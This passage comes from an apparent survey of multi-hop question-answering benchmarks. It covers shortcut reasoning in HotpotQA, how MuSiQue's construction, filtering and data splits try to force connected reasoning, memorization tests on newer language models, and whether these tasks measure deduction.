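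They also trained XLNet on the incomplete contexts to see how well a system could do when trained to reason this way. It identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. Evidently a system can find most of the supporting facts one by one.

The 17.5 points are best read as a low estimate. A system that finds the right answer with a paragraph missing might still connect the two when it has both, as the graduate students presumably did. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that systems may behave differently on partial and full contexts, and that the test is unfair to a system that already knows the missing fact and correctly connects it to the one it has. Lucky guesses also count, since a system with one article missing can still pick the right option on a comparison question about half the time. Even with generous allowances for these problems,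 a large part of XLNet's score did not depend on having both paragraphs.

Trivedi and colleagues address this by asking systems whether they have enough information. They turn each HotpotQA question into a group of three versions. Two versions each lack one gold paragraph. The third has both gold paragraphs but one fewer distractor, so that length doesn't reveal which version is complete. A system has to label the first two as insufficient and the third as sufficient, and then answer the third. A system that gets any label wrong scores zero for the whole group.

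If the paragraph on the Cold War were missing, a system that looks for each fact separately would still find that India became independent in 1947, and might use another paragraph about a war that began in 1950. It would then have two facts of the right kind and would classify the context as sufficient. A system that compares the dates would detect the mismatch.

XLNet, trained specifically for disconnected reasoning, scored 59.8 answer F1 on the original benchmark but only 40.7 on the altered one. On a stricter score that also counts supporting sentences, it reached 36 on the altered benchmark, 47 on one with Jiang and Bansal's false paragraphs, and 33 with both changes. The alteration therefore removes much of the problem, but far from all of it.

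### Asking the sub-questions

Tang and colleagues' sub-question test leaves all the paragraphs in place. The person who checked their split questions removed any that did not really require two steps, so the remaining 1,000 should be among HotpotQA's better questions. Even so, by exact match, half or more of the systems' right answers came with a wrong answer to a sub-question.

Tang and colleagues tested three systems, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA. DecompRC answers questions by splitting them in two, and the researchers used its splitting method to write the sub-questions. Even by their looser standard, it still got a sub-answer wrong in 38.4% of the questions it answered correctly. That standard accepts an answer whose F1 is above 80, or above 60 if the system's answer contains the correct one or is contained in it.

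We can also use Tang and colleagues' counts to examine how much getting the first step wrong hurts a system. The figures below show the share of whole questions each system answered correctly, by the looser standard, depending on how it did on each half.

| System | First half right | First half wrong | Second half right | Second half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 75% | 65% | 88% | 46% |
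| DecompRC | 79% | 73% | 92% | 42% |
| CogQA | 70% | 60% | 85% | 29% |

Failing the first step, such as identifying the Schwarzenegger film, lowered a system's chance of a correct final answer by only 6 to 10 percentage points. If the system needed the film to find the year of the Guns N' Roses promo, failing to identify it should usually have led to a wrong final answer. Failing the second step matters much more, as expected, because that step has the same answer as the whole question. A system might identify the film while answering the full question yet fail when asked about it directly, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the cases.

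Some newer benchmarks include sub-questions from the start. *Omanic* (2026), for example, has 967 four-hop questions, each with four sub-questions and their answers. Annotators spent more than 300 hours preparing them.

### Do newer language models take the same shortcuts?

BERT and XLNet were trained on tens of thousands of HotpotQA questions before being tested. Language models that answer after seeing only a few examples have less opportunity to learn a benchmark's quirks, so they might be less prone to shortcuts. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, checked this by repeating three of the older tests, mainly on Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023.

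The model still scored 44.2 F1 without the paragraph that supplies the bridge entity, compared with 68.7 on a somewhat different set of complete questions, so it could often answer without the first hop. However, Jiang and Bansal's false paragraphs had no effect on it or on two larger models.

On Tang and colleagues' questions, Llama-2-13B got a sub-answer wrong in about 20% of the questions it answered correctly, roughly half the rate of the older systems, although Bhuiya and colleagues used a looser standard. Its main weakness was in combining the two steps. In 25% of all the questions, it got both sub-answers right but the full question wrong, compared with 4% or 5% for the older systems under the looser standard.

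Bhuiya and colleagues then wrote false paragraphs that form a complete chain to a wrong answer. One HotpotQA question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is "Spy Hunter", and Adam Dawes created the remake. The false paragraphs describe "Road Blaster", a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and a 2003 remake of it by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4, which had answered correctly before, now answered "Jonathan Fields".

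With such paragraphs added, GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1 and Llama-2-70B from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points on the hardest version, which has four false paragraphs. People had no difficulty with the altered questions. But a model that answers "Jonathan Fields" may well have taken both steps, from a game to its remake and from the remake to its creator, after choosing the wrong game because it overlooked the company's name. For Llama-2 and Mixtral, another open model, false paragraphs that formed a connected chain lowered scores more than unconnected ones, which suggests that these models do follow links between paragraphs. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern.

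*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness with simple deductions such as "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal." Language models tended to guess when the problems included distracting premises. A small model trained on such problems also guessed at first, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. Models that fail to connect two premises may therefore be able to learn to do so through training.

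*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) gave GPT-5-mini 50 HotpotQA questions with many selections of their source texts, and instructed it to reply "N/A" if the answer did not follow from the texts provided. An algorithm searched for selections that were enough to produce a right answer, skipping those it could rule out. With a simulated reader that always needs both gold texts, the algorithm skipped about three quarters of the selections, because only a quarter contain both. With GPT-5-mini it could skip no more than half, largely because the model guessed right answers without having both texts.

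Some of those guesses may have come from memory. *GRASP* found that Google's Gemini does surprisingly well on HotpotQA without any paragraphs. A test that removes a paragraph can't distinguish a model that exploits weak distractors from one that has memorized the missing fact. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, concludes that they frequently recall a direct link between the first and last entities or follow surface patterns.

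To prevent models from answering from memory, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, replaced the facts in MuSiQue's gold paragraphs with invented ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an exact match score of zero without any paragraphs and 50.9 with the altered ones, so it had to be using the texts. Adding false chains that branch off from the true one at different hops lowered its score to 47.7 in one comparison and 44.3 in another.

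That loss is smaller than the ones Bhuiya and colleagues found, but the two tests differ too much for the smaller loss to be evidence of progress. Yun and colleagues' false chains involve different relations from the true ones, which should make them easier to reject than a near-copy like "Road Blaster". On HotpotQA itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.5 F1 in the same study, about the same as the graduate students scored on bridge questions with one of the gold paragraphs missing.

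## How does MuSiQue make each step depend on the one before?

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue so that skipping steps would not improve a system's chance of answering correctly. In their comparison, a system that gets a single hop right with probability p gets all k hops right with probability at most p^k, while skipping to the last hop succeeds with probability r at any length. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, p^k equals r at k = ln r / ln p ≈ 3.1, so skipping is more likely to succeed from four hops on. A system trained to maximize correct answers would then learn to skip steps on the questions meant to test the deepest reasoning. To prevent this, r has to be below p^k. At four hops, that means below 41% when p = 0.8 and below 66% when p = 0.9.

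A system can also skip just part of a chain. Suppose it answers each hop correctly 80% of the time when it has the previous answer. On a four-hop question, it can't answer the last hop without the third answer, but it can guess that answer half the time. By guessing, it succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time, compared with 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% if it takes all four steps. Making only the last hop hard to guess is not enough, so MuSiQue's design applies to every link in the chain.

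### The MuSiQue condition

One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of "Armageddon in Retrospect". A system is meant to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut first. But the paragraphs mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so the system can find the novel without knowing who wrote it. Trivedi and colleagues contrast this with a question that asks only which novel the author is best known for, in a context where several people are best known for some novel. This leaves three possible answers, and the system needs the author's name to choose between them.

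This suggests a test for any link between two sub-questions: blank out the bridge entity in the second one and see whether a strong model can still answer it. To state the test for a whole question Q, Trivedi and colleagues draw its decomposition as a graph G_Q. Each sub-question q_i, with answer a_i, is a node, and an edge (q_j, q_i) means that q_i needs the answer a_j. M(q; C) is the model's answer to q given the paragraphs C, the symbol ∅ stands for no paragraphs, and the superscript m_j marks a sub-question in which a_j is blank. The question meets what they call the MuSiQue condition if two inequalities hold. The first applies to every edge (q_j, q_i):

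$$M(q_i^{m_j};C)\neq a_i$$

The second applies to every sub-question q_i, whether or not it depends on another:

$$M(q_i;\varnothing)\neq a_i$$

The first half requires the model to fail on a sub-question whenever an earlier answer it depends on is missing. The last step of the McDonald's question depends on two earlier answers, so the model must fail both on "When did the first ___ open in England?" and on "When did the first McDonald's open in ___?" The second half also requires the model to fail on each complete sub-question when the model is given no paragraphs, which rules out answering from memory.

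Whether a question meets the condition depends on the paragraphs and on the model. The Vonnegut question might have met it if another satirist had appeared in the paragraphs, and a question that meets it with one model may fail with a better one.

### Choosing and pairing single-hop questions

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue's questions by joining existing single-hop questions, whereas HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote each question whole from two paragraphs. The single-hop questions came from five collections based on English Wikipedia: SQuAD, Natural Questions (which people had typed into Google), the English part of MLQA, and two sets built from facts that relate one entity to another, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Each came with its answer and a paragraph, so every MuSiQue question has a decomposition with intermediate answers. Tang and colleagues had to construct these for HotpotQA afterwards.

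Small error rates add up when questions are joined. If 5% of the single-hop questions were faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions would contain at least one faulty step. Trivedi and colleagues ran five large models on the single-hop questions and dropped every question for which no model produced even one word of the answer. They also dropped questions whose answer was not in the paragraph, questions with paragraphs under 20 words because they were too easy, and questions with paragraphs over 300 words because they would have made the final contexts too long. The model check must have removed some sound but difficult questions. The individual hops in MuSiQue are therefore fairly easy by design, and much of the difficulty should come from joining them.

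Two questions can form a pair if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be joined to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The two questions must come with different paragraphs, and the final answer can't appear in the first question. Trivedi and colleagues checked that both mentions refer to the same thing using software that labels types of entity, a Wikipedia search, and a model that links names to Wikipedia articles, and all three had to agree. People later checked the pairs and rejected only 8%.

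### Filtering out the shortcuts

Most pairs of questions that can be joined don't meet the condition. To filter them, Trivedi and colleagues tested the two questions in each pair separately with Longformer-Large, a language model built to read long texts. They divided the questions into five parts so that no model had to answer a question it had trained on, and averaged the results of two models for each.

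The first question of a pair had to be hard to answer from memory. It stayed in the pool if the models' average F1 was below 0.5 when they answered it without any paragraph.

The second question had to be hard to answer without the bridge entity. The models received it with the name blanked out, along with its gold paragraph and nine distractors retrieved by searching with the blanked question. A search for "Who succeeded ___?" would tend to find other successions, so the missing name matters. The question stayed if the models' average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if they had not both identified the gold paragraph perfectly.

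Trivedi and colleagues chose these limits by reading samples of the models' answers, and describe them as a compromise between excluding shortcuts and keeping enough questions. The second limit is lenient. If one model answers perfectly and the other scores zero, the average is 0.5, and the question can pass as long as either model made a mistake about the paragraphs.

Even so, only 26.5% of the second questions were kept, compared with 74.5% of the first questions. Many ordinary single-hop questions evidently have the same problem as the Vonnegut question, which is that the words around the name are enough to find the answer.

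### Six shapes

Trivedi and colleagues joined surviving pairs that share a sub-question into longer questions. They used six arrangements, which they illustrate with the examples below. The development-set counts for the plain chains come from *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to find the connection between two known entities. *CONRAG* kept only the plain chains, so subtracting its counts from the totals gives the number of questions that branch.

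| Shape | Example | Longest run of dependent hops | Development questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of two | First president of Namibia → Sam Nujoma → succeeded by Hifikepunye Pohamba | 2 | 1,252 |
| Chain of three | Billy Giles → Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling | 3 | 568 |
| Two hops feed a third | McDonaldization → McDonald's; Horndean → England; first McDonald's in England → 1974 | 2 | 192 |
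| Chain of four | Louis XVI style at court → Marie Antoinette → her mother, Maria Theresa → died in Vienna → occupied by Napoleon in 1805 | 4 | 246 |
| Two hops feed a third, which feeds a fourth | Aruba → South America; Prazeres → Portugal; Portugal's colony in South America → Brazil; Germans in Brazil → 5 million | 3 | 159, with the next shape |
| A chain of two and a separate hop feed the last | Philipsburg → Saint Martin → Caribbean; captors of Malakoff → the French; French arrival in the Caribbean → 1625 | 3 | |

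A quarter of the three-hop development questions and 39% of the four-hop ones branch. Only 246 of the 2,417 development questions, about one in ten, are plain chains that require a system to carry a result through four steps in a row. An average over all four-hop questions therefore understates how deep the plain chains go. It also includes too few of them to measure small differences, because an accuracy near 50% on 246 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way.

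The mix of shapes also differs between the training and development questions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which trains models on questions built from ones they can already answer, uses 512 three-hop and 512 four-hop training questions. Plain chains made up 85% of the three-hop sample, compared with 75% of three-hop questions in the development set. For four-hop questions, the shares were 54% in the sample and 61% in the development set.

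To keep the final questions readable, Trivedi and colleagues used only single-hop questions of up to ten tokens (words and punctuation marks) and limited their combined length. They removed any shorter question that formed part of a longer one. They also limited each bridge entity to 25 multi-hop questions and each single-hop question to 100.

### Separating training from test questions

These limits still allow a lot of reuse. MuSiQue has 24,814 answerable questions with 59,548 hops in total, but only 21,020 different single-hop questions, so each is used almost three times on average. There are 4,132 different final answers, or one for every six questions. If the questions had been split randomly between the training and test sets, many of the steps and answers in the test set would also have appeared in training.

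MuSiQue therefore treated two multi-hop questions as overlapping if they shared a single-hop question, a single-hop answer, or a paragraph. A program chose a training set that overlapped as little as possible with the remaining questions, then discarded any that still overlapped with it. It split the rest into development and test sets in a similar way, to keep the overlap between them small.

| Hops | Training | Development | Test | Total |
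|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,376 | 1,252 | 1,271 | 16,899 |
| 3 | 4,387 | 760 | 763 | 5,910 |
| 4 | 1,175 | 405 | 425 | 2,005 |
| All | 19,938 | 2,417 | 2,459 | 24,814 |

The training and development sets are almost completely separate. *Compositional Self-Improvement* excludes 22 training questions, about one in 900, because they match a development question or one of its sub-questions. A larger concern when comparing chain lengths is that four-hop questions make up 17% of the development set but only 6% of the training set, so a system trained on MuSiQue gets much less training on the longest questions.

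### Twenty paragraphs and seventeen writers

Trivedi and colleagues added distractors to bring each context up to twenty paragraphs. To find them, they deleted the intermediate answers from the sub-questions and searched with all the sub-questions at once. They searched only among paragraphs that contained the answer to some single-hop question in their pool, because a system might otherwise learn to recognise the kind of paragraph that people write questions about.

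Restricting the pool of distractors turned out to be necessary. A system that never saw the question picked out the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but scored zero when they came from the restricted pool. The F1 of a system that answers from a single paragraph also fell, from 41.7 to 32.0.

Using twenty paragraphs rather than ten is harder to justify as a defence against shortcuts. With distractors from the restricted pool, the longer context lowered answer F1 from 54.1 to 42.3 for a system that reads all the paragraphs and could in principle connect them, but the single-paragraph system's score rose slightly, from 28.0 to 32.0.

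People then turned each set of sub-questions into one question. Trivedi and colleagues had 100 Mechanical Turk workers try 20 examples each, and selected 17 to write the whole benchmark. Each writer saw the sub-questions, their paragraphs and the links between them, and first confirmed that each pair of names referred to the same entity. The composed question had to use every sub-question and have the same answer as the last one. The researchers sent out the work in nine batches. After each batch, they read 10 to 20 examples from every writer and sent comments where needed. They paid 25, 40 or 60 cents per question for two, three or four hops, or about $15 an hour and $11,000 in total.

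MuSiQue's writers had much less freedom than HotpotQA's. This gave more control over each link but made the questions less like the ones people actually ask. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026), which describes a system that splits a question only when a search fails to answer it, uses an example that asks when a battle started and identifies the city only as "the birthplace of the performer of III". The performer is the drummer Stanton Moore, and "III" is an album. A person who wanted to know about the battle would name the city.

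### Questions with a missing step

A system can do well on MuSiQue-Ans, the version with only answerable questions, without checking whether the context contains every fact it needs. Trivedi and colleagues therefore made a second version, MuSiQue-Full, which pairs each question with an unanswerable twin. To make the twin, they choose one sub-question at random and build a context without its answer. If they choose the first step of the Namibia question, for example, no paragraph mentions Sam Nujoma.

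The two questions in each pair have the same wording and mostly similar contexts, but one context lacks a fact needed for the answer. A system has to say whether each question is answerable, and it scores zero for the pair if it gets either wrong. Otherwise, its score is its F1 on the answerable question. The same group made a similar altered version of HotpotQA in 2020, but MuSiQue's known bridge entities make it easier to ensure that no other paragraph supplies the missing fact.

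On the test questions, the single-paragraph system fell from 35.7 F1 on the ordinary version to 2.3 on the pairs. It can't check whether the other paragraphs are there, so it should score low on a test of connected reasoning. The best system, which selects a few relevant paragraphs and then answers from them, fell from 52.3 to 34.8. Part of that fall comes from the scoring rule, since a system that guessed answerability at random would keep a quarter of its points.

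The labels are not perfect. One of the researchers judged 50 examples without seeing the labels and agreed with 45 of them. If that 90% agreement rate applies to each twin independently, a careful person would match both labels in about 81% of pairs.

### How people and systems scored

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA by giving the same group of workers 125 questions from each, with three workers answering each question. The workers saw all the paragraphs and could search and sort them, so this is a fairer human score than HotpotQA's original one, which came from people who had written the questions. The researchers trained the systems on a HotpotQA training set cut to about 20,000 questions to match the size of MuSiQue's. All the figures are answer F1.

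| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People, most common of three answers | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| People, best of three answers | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| Best system | 74.9 | 49.8 |
| System that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| System that sees only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| System that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 3.4 |

The best system was about 10 points behind people on HotpotQA and 28 behind on MuSiQue. People also scored 6.5 points lower on MuSiQue, though with 125 questions some of that difference could be chance. They identified supporting paragraphs about as well on MuSiQue (F1 of 93.9) as on HotpotQA (92.5), so they seem to have had little trouble with the longer contexts.

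A benchmark filtered with one kind of model may be hard only for that kind. To check, Trivedi and colleagues tested a system similar to HotpotQA's 2018 baseline, which has a quite different design from Longformer. It scored 13.6 on MuSiQue and 51.0 on HotpotQA, so MuSiQue is not hard only for the kind of model used to filter it.

They also rebuilt MuSiQue without some of its safeguards, to see how much each contributed. The full-context system in the table below is a Longformer that reads all twenty paragraphs at once.

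| Version of MuSiQue | Full context | One paragraph | Paragraphs without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 42.3 | 32.0 | 3.4 |
| Without the filter on pairs | 60.6 | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| Random split into training and development sets | 87.3 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

Without the filter, a system that reads all the paragraphs scores only 1.4 points higher than one that reads a single paragraph, compared with 10.3 points higher in the released version. Most of that advantage therefore depends on the filter. A model, rather than a person, wrote the unfiltered questions, and its more predictable wording may have made them somewhat easier for every system. But that can't easily explain why the gap between the two systems nearly closed.

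The random split had an even larger effect. A system that was never shown the question scored 69.5 F1, which it could do only because the same paragraphs and answers recurred across the training and test sets. This is a danger of building questions from reusable parts, and a similar benchmark made without controlling the split would produce high scores that are almost no evidence of reasoning.

### How hard is MuSiQue to cheat?

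Trivedi and colleagues conclude that MuSiQue is much harder to cheat on than HotpotQA. Their best evidence comes from a test for disconnected reasoning that they devised in 2020, in which a system never has all the gold paragraphs at once. Under this restriction, a system scored 37.8 on MuSiQue and 68.8 on HotpotQA.

The comparison looks less favourable to MuSiQue next to the same type of system's normal scores, which were 47.3 on MuSiQue and 74.9 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for up to 80% of the normal score on MuSiQue and 92% on HotpotQA, leaving 9.5 and 6.1 points out of its reach. The score available from shortcuts was 31 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, but the score of a system free to connect the facts was also almost 28 points lower.

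A system that scores 80 on MuSiQue must be doing something that the restricted system of 2021 could not, which is a stronger inference than the same score on HotpotQA would allow. But a score in the forties shows very little about whether a system connects its steps. The Longformer that read everything also scored about 42 at every chain length, as one would expect from a system that skips to the last hop.

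Another check reran the filter on the finished development set, using models trained on the final training questions. In each pair, 79.0% of the second questions passed, up from 26.5% in the original pool, and 87.7% of the first questions passed, up from 74.5%. The filter clearly had a lasting effect, but about a fifth of the links failed a test they had once passed, perhaps because some had only narrowly passed before and others failed when the models were better trained.

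Weak links matter more in longer questions, which have more links. A two-hop question has one link, a three-hop question two and a four-hop question three. If weak links were spread evenly and independently, every link would hold in 79% of two-hop questions, 62% of three-hop questions and 49% of four-hop questions. This is a rough calculation, and one weak link may let a system skip only part of the chain. But it suggests that the questions where a shortcut would help most are also the most likely to contain one.

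The formula requires every sub-question to be unanswerable without paragraphs, but Trivedi and colleagues checked this only for the first question of each pair. They reasoned that the test with the blanked name would already remove some of the second questions that models could answer from memory. But the two tests measure different things. A model may be unable to answer "What currency is used in ___?" and still answer correctly from memory when the blank is filled with "Northern Ireland".

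The models used for the check are also old now. In 2021, a system that saw only the question scored 4.6 F1. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine newer language models without the paragraphs, and the best of them, GPT-4o, got an exact match on 27% of MuSiQue questions. If GPT-4o replaced Longformer in the check, fewer sub-questions would probably pass the second half of the MuSiQue condition.

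MuSiQue has held up better than HotpotQA in this respect. GPT-4o got an exact match on 41% of HotpotQA questions and the other eight models on 26% to 39%, compared with 7% to 17% on MuSiQue. *GRASP* reports that Gemini's closed-book score is also much lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA.

Fang and colleagues suggest two reasons. HotpotQA is older, so models are more likely to have met its questions in training, and MuSiQue's method of joining questions ties them more closely to their paragraphs. There may also be a simpler reason. Almost half of MuSiQue's development questions have three or four hops, and a model that answers from memory has to know more facts to get them right.

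Fang and colleagues flagged 61% of the MuSiQue questions and 71% of the HotpotQA questions they examined in a broader search for signs of memorization. They flagged a question if DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, answered it without the paragraphs, failed on a reworded version, or gave the original answer after they changed the question to contradict it. These percentages are probably too high, because a model can fail on a reworded question without having memorized anything.

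A model can answer from memory and still take every step. If it recalls Sam Nujoma as Namibia's first president, and then recalls who succeeded him, it has taken both hops without reading a paragraph. This meets the first half of the MuSiQue condition and violates only the second. The model gets the same closed-book score as one that has memorized the whole question with its answer and takes neither hop.

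## In what sense do these benchmarks test deduction?

In a deductive inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with inferences that are only probable. Someone who knows that parrots and eagles fly may conclude that birds can fly, but has to withdraw that conclusion on learning that ostriches cannot. Most multi-hop questions are deductive in this sense, because the answer follows from the right facts. But they use only a small part of logic, and often rely on premises that the supplied paragraphs don't state.

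### Three questions in logical form

MuSiQue's question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" links three relations:

$$\text{DiedIn}(\text{Giles},x)\;\wedge\;\text{PartOf}(x,y)\;\wedge\;\text{Currency}(y,z)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The answer is the value of z for which some x and y make all three relations true. The paragraphs supply DiedIn(Giles, Belfast), PartOf(Belfast, Northern Ireland) and Currency(Northern Ireland, pound sterling). Substituting Belfast for x and Northern Ireland for y gives pound sterling for z. MuSiQue's decompositions have the same form. *Compositional Self-Improvement* explains that a later sub-question can refer to an earlier answer through a placeholder such as "#1", which a system fills in before moving on.

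The question asks about the currency used in Belfast, but the last fact is about Northern Ireland. Strictly speaking, the deduction is missing a premise, and the reader has to assume that a city uses the currency of the region it belongs to. This is obviously true, but the same step would fail for populations, since Belfast has fewer people than Northern Ireland.

A comparison question needs a different final step. One in 2WikiMultiHopQA asks who lived longer, Theodor Haecker (4 June 1879 to 9 April 1945) or Harry Vaughan Watkins (10 September 1875 to 16 May 1945). Watkins was born earlier and died later, so he lived longer. The reader doesn't have to subtract the dates, but does need to know how dates are ordered and how they determine the length of a life.

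For an intersection, where one entity has to fit several descriptions, we can take a step from MuSiQue's question about Germans in Brazil. Earlier steps identify South America and Portugal, and the next asks for the colonial holding x that satisfies:

$$\text{In}(x,\text{South America})\;\wedge\;\text{GovernedBy}(x,\text{Portugal})$$

Brazil satisfies both conditions. MuSiQue counts this as one hop because a single sub-question covers both relations, so the number of hops does not always equal the number of logical conditions.

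Two facts about Brazil show that it fits the question, but not that it is the only answer. This matters more for an example from Mavi and colleagues, "Who is the only person to win an olympic medal and a Nobel prize?" One text can show that Philip Noel-Baker won the medal and another that he won the prize, but concluding that he is the only person to win both requires a further premise that nobody else has.

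### The case for calling it deduction

Mavi and colleagues make deduction part of the task by requiring the answer to follow from the supplied contexts. *BRIEF* (2024), a paper on compressing retrieved texts, generates multi-hop questions that call for "a series of inferential or deductive steps".

The benchmarks are also convenient for studying deduction. The gold paragraphs contain the main premises, the intended number of steps is known in advance, and a program can check the short answer. MuSiQue adds the intermediate answers, so if a system gives the wrong currency, researchers can test the Belfast and Northern Ireland steps separately. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), which tests an agent that verifies its findings as it goes, uses HotpotQA and MuSiQue because each hop produces a statement that can be checked and that the next hop needs.

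Even on this view, only part of answering a multi-hop question is reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe answering a single-hop sub-question as querying one piece of knowledge, and combining the answers as inference. They list Natural Questions, a source of MuSiQue's single-hop questions, among tasks that do not require reasoning because a system can match the answer. By this standard, finding out where Giles died is a lookup, and the reasoning is using "Belfast" to decide what to look up next.

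### The case for calling it retrieval and composition

Other researchers emphasise finding the evidence. After finding that many HotpotQA questions need only one paragraph, Min and colleagues suggested that evaluation might move towards retrieval from large and varied collections of evidence. Bänziger and colleagues turn MuSiQue's plain chains into a search for a path between two entities. For example, their version would ask how Billy Giles and the pound sterling are related, and expect the system to find the links, Belfast and Northern Ireland. *HyperProve* (2026), a question-answering system, describes MuSiQue as a test of "compositional reasoning" over several passages.

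The two descriptions are compatible. A database could answer the Giles question by joining tables of deaths, places and currencies, which would be both retrieval and a valid inference. The choice of description matters more when a system fails, since overlooking Belfast in a long text is an error of retrieval rather than inference.

Having to search a longer text can by itself lower a model's accuracy. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested four open models on questions about facts and rules written in the programming language Prolog. When the question was about a single stated fact, and so required no deduction, the models averaged 99% accuracy on programs of about 130 tokens and 86% on programs of about 2,600 tokens. MuSiQue's twenty paragraphs present a similar search problem, in ordinary prose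 that is harder to read than Prolog.

### Rules that the reader has to supply

2WikiMultiHopQA makes some of the unstated premises explicit. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* describes 28 logical rules, found with a program that looks for regularities in databases and then checked by hand. If father(a, b) means that a's father is b, one rule is:

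$$\text{father}(a,b)\wedge\text{father}(b,c)\Rightarrow\text{grandfather}(a,c)$$

One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. One paragraph gives the 6th Earl as his father, and another gives the 5th Earl as the 6th Earl's father. The question doesn't mention the 6th Earl or spell out the two steps, so the reader has to know that a paternal grandfather is a father's father. By contrast, "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" spells out both steps. In the benchmark, questions like the first are labelled "inference" and those like the second "compositional". Only about 4% of its questions are inference questions.

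A baseline system gave an exact match on 41.1% of inference questions and 50.4% of compositional ones, which suggests that having to supply the rule makes a question harder. On F1, however, it did slightly better on the inference questions (62.6 against 59.9). Family names may explain this, because a system that wrongly answers "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter" instead of the 5th Earl still gets five of the six words right and an F1 score of 83.

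The system also had to output the relations that led to its answer. Its F1 on this task was 2.9 for inference questions and 17.7 for compositional ones. It predicted the relations from the wording of the question, which probably helped little when the question asked about a grandfather but the relation needed was "father".

Sometimes the text lacks a fact needed to deduce the answer. The database behind 2WikiMultiHopQA lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the sentence matched to this fact says only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation, so a reader has to guess the marriage from their shared surname. Filters removed many such cases, but a manual check of 100 training questions still found eight in which the text and the database did not match.

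### What tests with explicit rules add

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) uses problems whose rules are written in English. In one problem, Charlie is blue and big, and the task is to decide whether he is quiet. The rules include "If someone is blue then they are kind", "Kind people are young" and "If someone is big and young then they are quiet". Applying them in turn shows that Charlie is kind, then young, then quiet.

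These rules apply to anyone, whereas the facts in the Giles question concern one man, one city and one region. The problem also contains the rule "If someone is young and not kind then they are big", which a solver can use only after establishing that someone is not kind. HotpotQA and MuSiQue do not systematically test general rules or negation.

ProofWriter also tests whether a system can recognize that a statement does not follow. In one version, anything the system cannot prove counts as false. In the other, the system must answer "Unknown" if it can prove neither the statement nor its opposite. MuSiQue's paired unanswerable questions come close to the second version, but a system can tell from the question's wording which links to check, whereas in ProofWriter it has to rule out every possible proof.

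Another difference is the choice of steps. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which asks about chains of categories. In one example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and the solver must decide whether Fae is "not herbivorous". After concluding that Fae is a carnivore, the solver can apply either "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" or "Carnivores are mammals". Both give true conclusions, but only the first leads directly to the answer.

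In five-hop proofs about made-up categories, 93% of the steps written by InstructGPT, a 2022 model, correctly applied the expected rule. Its failed proofs most often went wrong when it took a valid step in an unhelpful direction, so it could fail by choosing steps poorly even though it made few logical errors.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell et al., 2026) measures this difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps a solver must search ahead to know which step to take next. In one problem, the solver must prove that Eve is Alice's great-great-grandmother. Alice's father is Bob, and the solver can continue through Bob's mother or his father. It has to look three steps ahead to see that only the mother's side leads to Eve. If there is only one possible next step, the lookahead is one, no matter how long the chain is. The Giles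 question is closer to this simpler case, because the reader can see from its wording that they need to find the place of death first and then the currency.

### How scores change with more deduction steps

The rule-based tests are useful for comparison because they separate deduction from most of the difficulty of reading Wikipedia. PrOntoQA's original experiments used one, three and five hops. InstructGPT did well at one and three hops, but at five its accuracy fell to chance when the statements appeared in the reverse order of the proof.

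When the categories were real and the statements about them true, accuracy did not fall between three and five hops. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, which let the model skip steps. *DeduCE* (2025) reports a similar effect with school mathematics problems. Models' deductions stayed consistent regardless of the number of hops on the original problems, which they had apparently memorized, but became less consistent with more hops on altered ones. HotpotQA and MuSiQue use real facts, so remembered answers could also hide a decline in performance as hops increase on these benchmarks.

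A stated depth can also exaggerate how much deduction a problem needs. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) therefore counts mandatory steps, which appear in every possible proof under a given set of rules. ProofWriter's depth-five problems have 4.7 mandatory steps on average, but those in another collection, FLD×2, have only 2.1 because a solver can often combine the premises in a different order. The researchers then built problems in which every planned step is mandatory.

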